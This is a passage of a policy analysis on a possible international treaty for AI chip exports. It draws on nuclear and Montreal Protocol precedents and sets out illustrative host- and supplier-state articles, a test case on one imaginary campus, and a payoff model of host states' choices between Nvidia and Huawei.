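The treaty left details open. In 1974 India, which had not joined, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines aren't binding, but they have become stricter. In 1992 members agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, and in 2011 they made the Additional Protocol a condition for enrichment exports. By September 2026 the Protocol was in force for 146 countries.

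Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have also bent its rules for political reasons. In 2008 they exempted India at Washington's urging. China has built reactors in Pakistan that most other members considered outside the rules, saying it had agreed to build them before it joined. If the United States supplies enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia, it will depart from a guideline it pushed for. Washington could argue that the bilateral safeguards meet an exception for "appropriate safeguards agreements" made in cooperation with the IAEA, but that exception is for countries still in the process of adopting the Additional Protocol.

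The nuclear system also covers Taiwan, which can't join the NPT as a state because most governments don't recognize it as one. The United States has a nuclear agreement with Taiwan's representative office, and the IAEA applies safeguards there, including those of the Additional Protocol. A chip treaty would need a similar arrangement, because it would be of little use without Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

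### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each member country must cut its production and consumption on a fixed schedule. A country that stayed out would still have benefited from the repaired ozone layer and could have attracted factories from countries that joined.

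Article 4 removed most of that advantage. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and stop exporting to them starting in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

Suppose a country can save $10 million a year by staying out, and its trade with the whole world in these chemicals and products is worth $40 million a year to it. If parties account for a share s of that trade, the ban costs the country $40 million × s, and joining pays when:

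40 × s > 10, so s > 25 percent

Every country that joins increases s for those still outside. The difficulty is getting past 25 percent, because until then each country does better by waiting. Article 16 addressed this by delaying the treaty's entry into force until 11 states or regional organizations, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Staying out was therefore already expensive by the time the ban applied. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, partly because of the ban and partly because the science was clear and substitutes were affordable.

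A non-party could still trade if the parties found that it was following the rules and reporting its data. That exception made the ban easier to defend as fair. A similar exception for chips would be another way to include Taiwan.

If all supplier states refused to sell advanced chips to hosts outside a treaty, those hosts would have a strong reason to join. Banning what their data centers produce would be much harder. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Customs officers can't tell how a circuit board was cleaned, and an AI model's answer likewise carries no reliable sign of which data center produced it.

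Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. A Multilateral Fund pays the agreed extra costs of complying, and donor and recipient countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The treaty states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on this money and on access to technology. If a developing country can't comply because the help was inadequate, it can notify the other parties, who must meet to consider the matter before starting proceedings against it.

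Saudi Arabia and the UAE need no such help, but a poorer host might need money for a chip register, trained customs officers and customer checks. Giving hosts extra time to comply is riskier. Most AI chips are in use for less than ten years, so with a ten-year delay a host could buy and scrap a whole generation before its duties began. It would be safer to give small data centers lighter duties and apply the full rules to large ones from the first day.

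Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol, added in 1997 after a black market in CFCs emerged, requires each country to license both imports and exports. Every legal shipment then leaves records in two countries. If Germany has licensed the export of 100 tons to a country that has licensed only 60, the two governments can investigate the discrepancy. This licensing system fits chips better than anything else in the treaty. It needs no new technology, and Malaysia already requires permits for exporting American AI chips, but it wouldn't detect remote access to them.

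Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own data on ozone-depleting substances each year, and a committee of ten parties examines suspected breaches. The committee usually begins by asking for a plan to return to compliance and offering help, but the parties can suspend a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade. In 1995, when Russia was about to miss its deadline for ending CFC production, the parties restricted its exports and supported international funding to close its factories. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000. A similar committee could give chip suppliers penalties stronger than a letter but weaker than a full cutoff, which the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security has lacked in dealing with partners.

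### Two recent agreements that touch chips

The United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on October 26, 2025. The United States set its tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 percent, with exemptions for some goods. In the section on economic and national security, Malaysia agreed to cooperate on controlling sensitive technology and to align with existing unilateral American export controls. It also has to stop its companies from "backfilling," or selling what American controls keep others from selling.

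The clause in Malaysia's agreement with the United States is written as a legal obligation, which makes its wording stronger than anything the UAE or Saudi Arabia is publicly known to have promised on chips. But it is unclear whether Malaysia must follow only the American controls that existed when it signed or every later change too. If later changes count, BIS could alter Malaysia's duties without its consent. Malaysian ministers defended the text by saying that the country would act through its own laws and only on concerns it shared. The agreement does not provide for chip inspectors or guarantee a supply of chips. The main penalty is that Washington could end the agreement and raise tariffs again.

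The US-Malaysia agreement does not appear to have entered into force, which would require both governments to complete their domestic procedures. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs didn't authorize them. The ruling weakened the basis of the agreement by removing much of the threat against Malaysia and much of what Malaysia had gained by signing. Malaysia's promise on export controls depended on the tariffs, even though the two issues were unrelated. A security commitment is more reliable when the supplier offers chips in return, because a host that wants more chips has a continuing reason to comply.

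In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centers. Signatories of its declaration say they will protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from undue access or control by countries of concern. The first to sign included the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the UAE and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes machines that every leading chip factory needs, attended the launch without signing, and Taiwan took part as a guest.

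The Pax Silica declaration is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't guarantee anyone chips. Singapore had been a signatory for almost a year when BIS imposed the new license requirement on it in November 2026. Still, Pax Silica brings supplier and host states into one group, which the bilateral deals don't. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with informal meetings and nonbinding guidelines.

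### Where chips differ

Nuclear safeguards have no end date because plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. AI chips lose most of their value within about five or six years, so a host's duties for a particular shipment could end after that, which should make them easier to accept. Cutting off supply also affects a chip host sooner than a reactor owner. If new chips double in speed every two years, a host that gets none for six years will be using chips an eighth as fast as the latest ones. A reactor, by contrast, can run for 60 years, and its owner may be able to buy fuel from another country.

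Unlike chips, uranium can't be used over a network, so an inspector who finds all of it in place has learned most of what matters. Careful accounting for material is the strongest part of the nuclear system, but with chips it would address only half of the problem. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would also have to cover remote rentals, because otherwise a company in a non-party state could rent the chips its country isn't allowed to buy.

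Permitted and forbidden civilian uses are harder to separate for AI chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, so governments can write a limit such as 5 or 20 percent into an agreement. The same AI chips can run a hospital's software and help design a weapon. The nearest measurable substitute is the number of chips, but a large cluster isn't evidence of a harmful purpose. AI chips also have far more buyers, since businesses and universities almost everywhere want them, while only about 30 countries have nuclear power plants.

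The small number of suppliers makes strict conditions easier to impose on chips than on reactors, at least for now. Saudi Arabia could invite reactor bids from four countries, but it can't do the same for the most advanced AI chips. But a dominant supplier also has less reason to bind itself. Nuclear exporters accepted common rules partly because each feared losing sales to a less careful rival, and American chip companies don't yet have a rival that can export on their scale. If China becomes that rival, common rules will be more valuable to Washington but harder to negotiate, because American chip controls are aimed largely at China. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT together because both wanted fewer nuclear powers.

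## Writing host-state duties into a treaty

Researchers have published several proposals for treaties on AI chips. Most aim to limit the training of dangerous AI models, so they cover chip registers and inspections in detail but contain little about a data center's customers or owners, who are among Washington's main concerns about data centers abroad. They also give host states few rights against a supplier. A treaty that exchanged chips for security commitments would need articles on customers and owners, and on host states' rights.

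### The published proposals

The Secure Chips Agreement is the proposal closest to the current bargain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. To qualify, a country would have to regulate its AI developers in line with those safeguards and track its chips.

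Members would also have to keep their chips out of "excessively risky" training runs, a phrase the treaty would need to define. Under the domestic rules Belfield proposes alongside the agreement, a developer would submit a risk assessment before a very large training run, and regulators could eventually refuse permission. A host without a competent AI regulator could hardly keep this promise.

Belfield would build up the agreement in four stages:

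1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers, from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder of a diverted chip is responsible for it. Auditors make random checks.
3. New chips must have security features, such as location checks or limits on how fast they can exchange data with other chips.
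4. Members withhold advanced chips from countries that don't take part in the agency.

The first three stages mostly bind chip companies and the states where they are based. Host states face the full requirements only at the fourth, when they must regulate developers or go without chips. A country that falls short can qualify later, but it has no right to a decision, because Belfield says only that the members "can reassess." Belfield expected the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent such limits. Both have since obtained chips through bilateral deals whose published terms do not require them to regulate AI developers.

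*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty, the most detailed published text on what states must do about the chips on their territory. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI that is smarter than humans at every task, and their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Within 120 days, each party must declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and place it in a monitored facility. The party must also update its register every 90 days and accept continuous on-site checks of how the chips are used.

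The United States and China would run this system through a council in which each has a veto. A host such as the UAE would have all the duties but no vote unless the two countries admitted it to the council.

Other proposals would require less of hosts. Article V of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require states to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a possible treaty requiring states to account for their chips and the machines that make them, and to keep the best chips only in certain kinds of places, such as factories, data centers and storage sites. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would place most of the duties on exporters. An international body would decide which buyers could have chips and how many,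 much as BIS did under the AI Diffusion Framework, and violators could lose their export privileges.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals gives a rough idea of who would bear the duties. Seven include on-site inspectors, whom a host state would have to admit. Four require approval before a training run and two would license developers or users, and these duties fall mainly on developers. Only two require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal comes closest to binding developers alone. It has licenses and training approvals but no inspectors or customer checks, though it also includes a chip register.

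### Results and due diligence

A treaty can require a state to achieve a result or to make a proper effort. A host that must deliver a list of chips by March 1 has a duty of result, and it breaches that duty if it misses the deadline, however hard it tried. Under a duty of due diligence, a host is in breach only if it failed to do what a reasonable government in its position would have done.

The International Court of Justice applied the second standard to the prevention of genocide in 2007. It held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it but need not succeed, and that Serbia had broken this duty because it did nothing to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica. In a 2010 case about pulp mills in Uruguay, the court explained that due diligence requires a government to have good rules and to enforce them with some vigilance, including against private companies.

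A duty of due diligence suits customer checks because a customer with genuine papers and a false story can get past a careful operator and a careful regulator. Few governments would accept a duty of result, which would make them liable for every such case. It would also discourage them from looking for barred customers, because each one a regulator found would be evidence of a breach. Under due diligence, finding one helps show that the checks work.

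Under a due diligence duty, a lax host can always say it tried. Drafters can limit this weakness by adding minimum steps as duties of result, such as passing a law on customer checks and auditing every large operator once a year.

The choice of verb also matters. Scher and colleagues write that each party "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities, but ask only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. They presumably meant "ensures" to create a duty of result. But in 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state's duty to "ensure" that deep-sea mining companies follow the rules is a duty of due diligence. A drafter who wants a duty of result should use blunter wording, such as "no large cluster shall operate outside a declared facility."

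### An illustrative draft

The articles below are illustrations. No government has proposed them, and the numbers in them are only starting points.

> **Article 1.** A host state is any party on whose territory a data center covered by Article 2 stands, whoever owns it.

The Framework left unclear whether the company's government or the host state had to give assurances. Article 1 requires them from the host state, where inspectors need access to the site.

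The hardest choice is whether to include supplier states. A treaty that binds every state hosting data centers would also bind the United States, which would have to admit inspectors to data centers in Virginia. If the treaty exempted the United States, operators in Malaysia would have duties that their competitors in Virginia did not. The nuclear system offers a compromise, since the United States voluntarily draws up a list of civilian nuclear sites that the IAEA may inspect.

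> **Article 2.** Articles 4 to 6 apply to data centers above 12 million TPP, and Articles 3, 7 and 8 to those above 158 million TPP.

The bilateral deals have no common threshold, and existing rules and proposals differ enormously:

| Level | TPP | H100 equivalents | Nvidia GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest undeclared cluster under the draft by Scher and colleagues | 253,184 | 16 | 4 |
| BIS's remote access threshold | 12 million | 760 | 200 |
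| Smallest site that satellites reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten | 158 million | 10,000 | 2,600 |
| The Framework's national cap | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,000 |

The illustration applies the heavier duties only to sites that other countries could find on their own, so a host would gain little by leaving one off its list. For smaller sites, the treaty depends more on the host's honesty. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether investigators could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

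The difficulty is keeping the number up to date. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To cover the same capability after two years, the lower threshold would have to drop to a ninth of its starting value:

12 million ÷ 9 ≈ 1.3 million TPP, or about 84 H100 equivalents

As chips get faster, more ordinary businesses would exceed any fixed size limit. Under the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it. Hosts would probably want a vote on such changes, perhaps like the Montreal Protocol's, under which a two-thirds majority can tighten certain limits for all parties.

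Operators could also avoid a threshold by dividing a site on paper. BIS's test for "linked" data centers is open to argument. The Scher draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, work on the same tasks or have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, a speed that an inspector can measure.

> **Article 3.** Each host state shall by law require operators to meet the security standard in Annex A, and shall block new chip deliveries to any site that does not meet it.

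Annex A, which still has to be written, would specify the "robust US security standards" that the May 2025 agreement with the UAE mentioned but did not define. If the annex refers to FedRAMP High, an American agency can change the host's treaty duties by revising its own baseline, but an annex that copies the current baseline will soon be out of date.

A security standard set too high would exclude everyone. The research organization RAND has devised five security levels, the highest of which are meant to withstand attacks by states. Belfield notes that in 2024 no company had reached the third. A treaty could start by requiring what good operators already do and let a committee of host and supplier experts raise the standard with a year's notice.

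> **Article 4.** Each host state shall exercise due diligence to prevent any barred user from renting more than 12 million TPP in total from data centers on its territory.

The duty to check customers currently comes from BIS rules, license conditions and private contracts such as the one between Microsoft and G42. All of these bind companies, and a company cannot see what its customers rent from other companies. A government can add up each customer's rentals from every operator in its territory without reading the customer's data, so it can accept a stronger duty than any company could. Ansari describes a scheme by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the count reaches set fractions of a limit.

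The treaty also has to specify who is barred from using the chips. BIS's license requirement follows the US arms-embargo list, which includes China, but naming China in a treaty would be awkward for hosts that trade with it. A neutral alternative is to bar users whose ultimate parent company is in a country that has not joined the treaty. China could then gain access by joining, which Washington may not want, and large companies in harmless non-member countries would lose access.

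> **Article 5.** Each host state shall keep a register of everyone who owns, controls or has a lender's claim on at least 10 percent of a covered data center, directly or through other companies, and shall give the other parties access to the register.

Unlike BIS's headquarters test, the register would reveal loans and minority stakes. Most hosts would also accept disclosure much more readily than the change of nationality that BIS wants from G42. Keeping the register would be a duty of result, while checking its accuracy would be a duty of due diligence.

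Disclosure is most sensitive where the owner is the government or a member of the ruling family. Such an owner may also supervise the regulator, as Sheikh Tahnoon's two roles in the UAE show. A stricter version of the article would require a regulator who does not answer to any of the owners. This would probably be the most valuable addition and the one Gulf governments would resist most.

> **Article 6.** Every 90 days, each host state shall report the type, serial number, location and owner of every AI chip in a covered data center. It shall also give 14 days' notice before chips leave a site.

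The two intervals come from the Scher draft, which also requires approval before every planned transfer. They would replace the unpublished reports that G42 and Humain owe under their licenses. The Scher draft counts broken chips as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction. That is wiser than the Framework's rule, which stopped counting broken or lost chips.

After the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers, hosts will worry about who can read the register, because an attacker could use a complete list of sites to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with missile bases, so they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams under a classified side agreement to the 1991 START treaty. Secrets would be harder to keep among dozens of parties. The new treaty's secretariat could hold the full list and give inspectors only the entries they need for a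 visit.

> **Article 7.** Each host state shall admit the treaty's inspectors to a covered data center within 48 hours of a request, and let them count chips that they choose at random.

Under Article 7, the host would consent once to inspections of every site above the upper threshold. The 2023 compute cap treaty is much weaker on this point because its parties commit only to negotiating in good faith on access for independent evaluators. A state that negotiated for years without reaching an agreement might never be in breach.

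Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that remote checks by the chips need better protection against tampering. Counting chips verifies only where they are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treat where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for as three separate things to verify. They examine methods that could be ready in about a year, and suggest that these methods could also help monitor international agreements.

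Trade secrets are an obstacle to inspections. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing their trade secrets, and suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a case with a second processor that could prove claims about how the chip is used without revealing the customer's work. Nobody has yet built a version that is secure enough. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), many chip users in countries under American restrictions are likely to want a way to prove that they are complying with their license terms, so some operators might welcome such a device.

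The hardest choice is whether to let inspectors into undeclared sites and military sites. The Scher draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violations if the council approves. Neither the UAE's armed forces nor the Pentagon would readily let foreign inspectors in. But if the treaty exempts military sites, a host could move chips into one before an inspection. Counting the chips that enter and leave exempt sites would be a reasonable minimum.

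> **Article 8.** A host state shall not seize a covered data center or its customers' data except by order of an independent court. It shall take reasonable precautions to protect the data center from attack.

This would shift the duty to prevent seizures from companies, where the Framework put it, to the government. The first half of Article 8 is a duty of result, because a government controls its own police. The second half requires only due diligence.

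Drafters would disagree most about the exception to the ban on seizing chips. The police would need one to investigate crimes committed with the chips, but if it were broad, a host could exploit it by passing a national security law and having a friendly judge sign the seizure order. The treaty could require the host to tell the owner's government about any seizure within 24 hours and to pay compensation if an arbitration panel later found the seizure unjustified.

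### What suppliers would owe

Under the July 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS weighs American security and foreign policy interests case by case, so an Emirati company it refuses may not know whether the problem was the company's physical security or the UAE's diplomacy.

> **Article 9.** A supplier state shall approve chip exports to a host state that complies with this treaty, unless the export fails criteria that the supplier has published.

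The Scher draft has a similar rule, a presumption of approval for chip sales between parties. It has no such presumption for chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build factories and then leave.

The United States would almost certainly want a national security exception. The main world trade agreement lets a country take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations. The United States argues that it alone can judge when this exception applies to its own actions. World Trade Organization panels disagreed in 2019 and again in 2022, when they ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs. The United States rejected the 2022 rulings. If a chip treaty copied that exception, Article 9 would give hosts very little. A narrower exception could require the supplier to invoke it in writing and renew it every six months.

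> **Article 10.** A supplier state shall give host states 90 days' notice of any new condition and consult them about it, except that in an emergency it may act at once for up to 60 days.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS took comments on its remote access rule only after the rule was in force. A supplier has one good reason to act without warning, since buyers would otherwise stockpile chips before the change. The treaty could limit each buyer's orders during the 90-day notice period to what it bought in the previous quarter.

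> **Article 11.** A supplier state that refuses a license shall give written reasons within 30 days, and the host state may challenge them before a panel of three arbitrators.

Some reasons will be based on intelligence the supplier cannot share with the host. The supplier could give the host a summary and show the evidence to arbitrators with security clearances.

If the host wins and the supplier still refuses to ship, the panel cannot send the chips itself. It could penalize the supplier by excusing the host from its duties, but this would leave chips already in the country with less protection. A safer remedy is to keep the duties for delivered chips in force and free the host from any promise not to buy from other suppliers.

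### Poorer hosts

> **Article 12.** A low-income host state shall have two extra years to apply Articles 4 and 5 to data centers below 158 million TPP, and supplier states shall pay the agreed costs of its registers and training.

The extra time depends on the size of the site as well as the country's income, because a poor country can host a rich company's campus. The seabed chamber addressed a similar danger in 2011, when it said that developing countries owe the same basic duties as rich ones when they sponsor deep-sea mining, since companies would otherwise look for sponsors "of convenience." Belfield uses the term "compute haven" for a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules.

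Reporting under Article 6 would start immediately everywhere. Scher and colleagues consider phasing in their own rules by data-center size, starting with sites above 100,000 H100 equivalents, but warn that a delay gives states more opportunity to hide chips. An early inventory reduces that risk and is one of the less burdensome duties.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that small countries get technical help through regional consortia, like the registries that distribute internet addresses, so that they can share experts instead of each hiring a full team. It also proposes that development banks fund pilot projects that use specially monitored chips in public services such as health care. In the Scher draft, the members of the council fund the regular budget. The suppliers could do the same under a chip treaty, since they gain the most from the security.

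### Testing the draft on one campus

An imaginary host state has a 1-gigawatt campus. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the campus holds about 320,000 GB300s, or 19 billion TPP, which is about 120 times the upper threshold. A state-owned company owns 60 percent of the campus, and an investment company in Luxembourg owns the other 40 percent. A fund from China, which has not joined the treaty, owns 30 percent of the Luxembourg company. The campus has customers in twenty countries, fifteen of which have joined the treaty.

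**Owners.** The Chinese fund's indirect stake is 12 percent:

0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

Article 5 therefore puts the stake on the register, although it would pass the headquarters test. If the fund had only 24 percent of the Luxembourg company, its stake would be 9.6 percent and would not appear. The 10 percent threshold is too high for a campus of this size, because an investment worth billions of dollars could go unregistered. The draft also has no rule for what happens after a stake is registered. A supplier could include a limit on such stakes in its published criteria under Article 9.

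Article 4 should also require host states to share their figures for large customers, because a customer renting in two countries can stay below BIS's threshold in each while exceeding it in total. Suppose a company with a parent in Shenzhen rents 120 GB300s on the campus and another 120 from a second operator in the same country. Each rental comes to 7.2 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and neither operator knows about the other rental. The host government can see that the total is 14.4 million and has to act. If the second operator is in a neighboring country, neither government sees more than 7.2 million, and both comply with Article 4 without acting.

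If a customer is in one of the fifteen member countries, the host can ask that country's government to confirm who owns the customer. The governments of the other five countries are not obliged to answer. A due diligence duty can allow for this difference by letting the host require certified ownership records from customers in those five countries and forbid large rentals to any that refuse. The host would then not be in breach if a good forgery got through.

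**Repairs.** At the failure rate that Meta reported for its H100s, about 80 chips would fail on the campus every day:

220 ÷ 16,384 ÷ 54 × 320,000 ≈ 80

Even if only half of them had to leave for repair, the operator would send out 40 chips a day and have to give 14 days' notice for each under Article 6. The article needs an exemption for repairs, with a log that inspectors can compare with the repair company's records.

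The smallest loss that matters under the draft is about 200 GB300s, which together reach 12 million TPP and make up 0.06 percent of the campus. Inspectors would need to sample about 4,800 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. At two minutes per chip, that would take 160 hours, or a week for four people. Article 7 doesn't say that the host must let them stay that long.

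**Protection.** The host government controls the company that holds the majority stake, so it could get customers' data without seizing anything, for example by having the board give its intelligence service an administrator's password. Article 8 covers seizures the state makes as an authority, but arguably not access it gains as an owner. The article should forbid the government from obtaining customers' data "in any capacity" without a court order.

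**Supply.** Suppose the supplier has delivered half of the chips and then refuses to license the rest. The host challenges the refusal, and the panel takes nine months to rule in its favor. If new chips double in speed every two years, the chips it ordered have lost almost a quarter of their speed relative to the latest ones:

1 − 2^(−9/24) ≈ 23 percent

The host has also been paying for half-empty data centers. Article 11 needs to set a deadline for the panel, perhaps 60 days, and give the host the right to exchange its old order for newer chips with the same total processing performance.

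## Getting supplier and host states to sign and stay in

A government will sign a chip treaty only if it expects to do better than under its current terms, and those terms differ widely among host states. Since July 2026, BIS (2026) has let the UAE's government and approved companies buy AI chips without a license. Polish companies need no license either, but Malaysian companies have needed one since November. The same treaty could therefore help Malaysia a great deal but offer Poland or the UAE very little.

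### What hosts would gain

Malaysia has been the most exposed to sudden changes. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS set a cap for Malaysia, dropped it and then imposed a license requirement. BIS announced the license requirement on November 15, and it took effect on November 19, so Malaysian developers had four days' notice for data centers that take years to plan and build. The 90 days' notice in the illustrative draft would have given them until mid-February 2027.

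The projects at stake are large. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites projections that Malaysia's data center capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027. It also forecast that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts there. A treaty would make the rules more predictable, but it would also require Malaysia to police customers like ByteDance, so developers would not regain the whole market they had planned for.

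Hosts also worry about events in the United States unrelated to their own conduct. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026, Hancock reported that Gulf governments feared the upheaval would make Washington slower to approve exports. Requiring the United States to decide license applications by published criteria would give hosts some protection against such delays.

The UAE would gain little from equal terms, because its terms are already better than its neighbors'. It might still sign to make its current terms last, since BIS can withdraw them at any time. Signing would protect Poland against a return of the 2025 caps, but Poland would have to accept inspectors and registers that it does not have to accept now.

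Hosts would get better terms by negotiating together. CSIS suggested that middle-tier countries might form a bloc and build a "Third Way," a modest set of their own AI systems that would depend less on Washington. A credible threat to do this would give the bloc more influence over a treaty's text than Malaysia or Indonesia has alone. But the UAE has little reason to join, because it has a good private deal to protect.

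### What suppliers would gain and lose

The United States would mainly gain help with enforcement. If thirty host states each assigned ten inspectors, they would have 300, twelve times as many enforcement officials as BIS had abroad in July 2026. A treaty could also cover data centers that American export law doesn't reach, such as one full of Huawei chips.

If it published criteria that applied to every host, Washington would give up speed and the freedom to demand different concessions from each. It has obtained investment pledges, help against Iran and changes in company ownership by bargaining country by country, and common criteria would end much of that. A seller with no serious rival usually does better by negotiating with each buyer separately.

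However, a supplier that can change its terms overnight gets less from hosts in return. A host that doubts its chips will arrive next year has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve and to put off expensive reforms. A binding promise of supply could get Washington firmer commitments. The value of such a promise depends on whether hosts could buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply the factories, machines and memory needed for advanced AI chips. American rules apply to many of their companies' products, but these countries have no vote on the rules. Belfield thinks such countries cooperate because they share American concerns about China and want to stay close to Washington. Under a treaty, they could vote on thresholds, get notice of changes and ask for a share of any compensation when new rules cost them sales.

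Supplier states can also offer controls on memory, which matter almost as much as controls on finished chips. South Korea makes most of the world's advanced memory, and Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, a third of the total, depend on stockpiled Samsung memory or smuggled memory.

Signing would expose these countries to Chinese retaliation. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned of shortages. A government that merely complies with American rules can tell Beijing it had no choice, an excuse it would lose by voting for them.

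### A host's three choices

An imaginary host state wants computing power equal to 100,000 H100s. It can sign a treaty, bargain with Washington alone or buy from Huawei. All the numbers below are invented except the chip prices. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300 and $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. The B300 has about 3.4 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100 and the Ascend has about half, so an H100 equivalent costs roughly $12,000 from Nvidia and $40,000 from Huawei.

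Each H100 equivalent is worth $50,000 to the host before subtracting the chip's price. If the host signs, 95 percent of its order arrives and its treaty duties cost $600 million. If it bargains alone, 70 percent arrives, and security duties and investments in America cost $500 million. Huawei asks for no security duties but delivers only half the order.

Signing: 0.95 × 100,000 × ($50,000 − $12,000) − $0.6 billion ≈ $3.0 billion

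Bargaining alone: 0.70 × 100,000 × ($50,000 − $12,000) − $0.5 billion ≈ $2.2 billion

Buying from Huawei: 0.50 × 100,000 × ($50,000 − $40,000) = $0.5 billion

The host signs. The next table changes the assumptions, with payoffs in billions of dollars:

| Change | Sign | Bargain alone | Buy from Huawei | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Sign |
| Huawei delivers the whole order | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Sign |
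| Huawei's chips are free, but only half arrive | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | Sign |
| Huawei delivers the whole order at $15,000 per H100 equivalent | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | Huawei |
| A bilateral deal delivers 95 percent | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.5 | Bargain alone |
| The same, but hosts outside the treaty pay a $200 million penalty | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.3 | Sign |
| Only 70 percent arrives under the treaty | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | Bargain alone |

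Huawei can win this host only by both supplying the whole order and cutting its price by more than half. A good bilateral deal is a much greater threat to the treaty, and the UAE has roughly such a deal. The treaty also fails if the supplier uses a security exception so often that signing doesn't make deliveries more reliable.

A host like Poland, which gets 95 percent of its order with no duties, has a payoff of $3.6 billion outside the treaty. It would sign only if staying out cost it more than $600 million or cut deliveries below about 79 percent. A treaty must therefore restrict trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol did, or it will attract only hosts that already face restrictions.

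The example probably makes Huawei look worse than it is for some buyers. Epoch AI finds that the two chips may offer the same performance per dollar when measured by memory speed, which TPP leaves out. If both chips were equally useful to the host per dollar, it would prefer Huawei once about 80 percent of the order arrived. The example also leaves out hosts that buy mostly American chips and use Chinese ones for a few government systems.

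### How many chips Huawei can supply

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to about 23 million. Huawei's output is thus less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range. The main limit on Huawei's output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

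Chinese buyers want more AI chips than Huawei can make. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in October 2026 that supply fell far short of domestic demand and that the company had no plans for a full overseas push for now, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese business report. The article also cites a Reuters report that quoted prices for the Ascend 950DT had risen 20 to 50 percent in two months. In the example, an increase of that size would leave the host with almost no gain, or a loss, from buying Huawei's chips.

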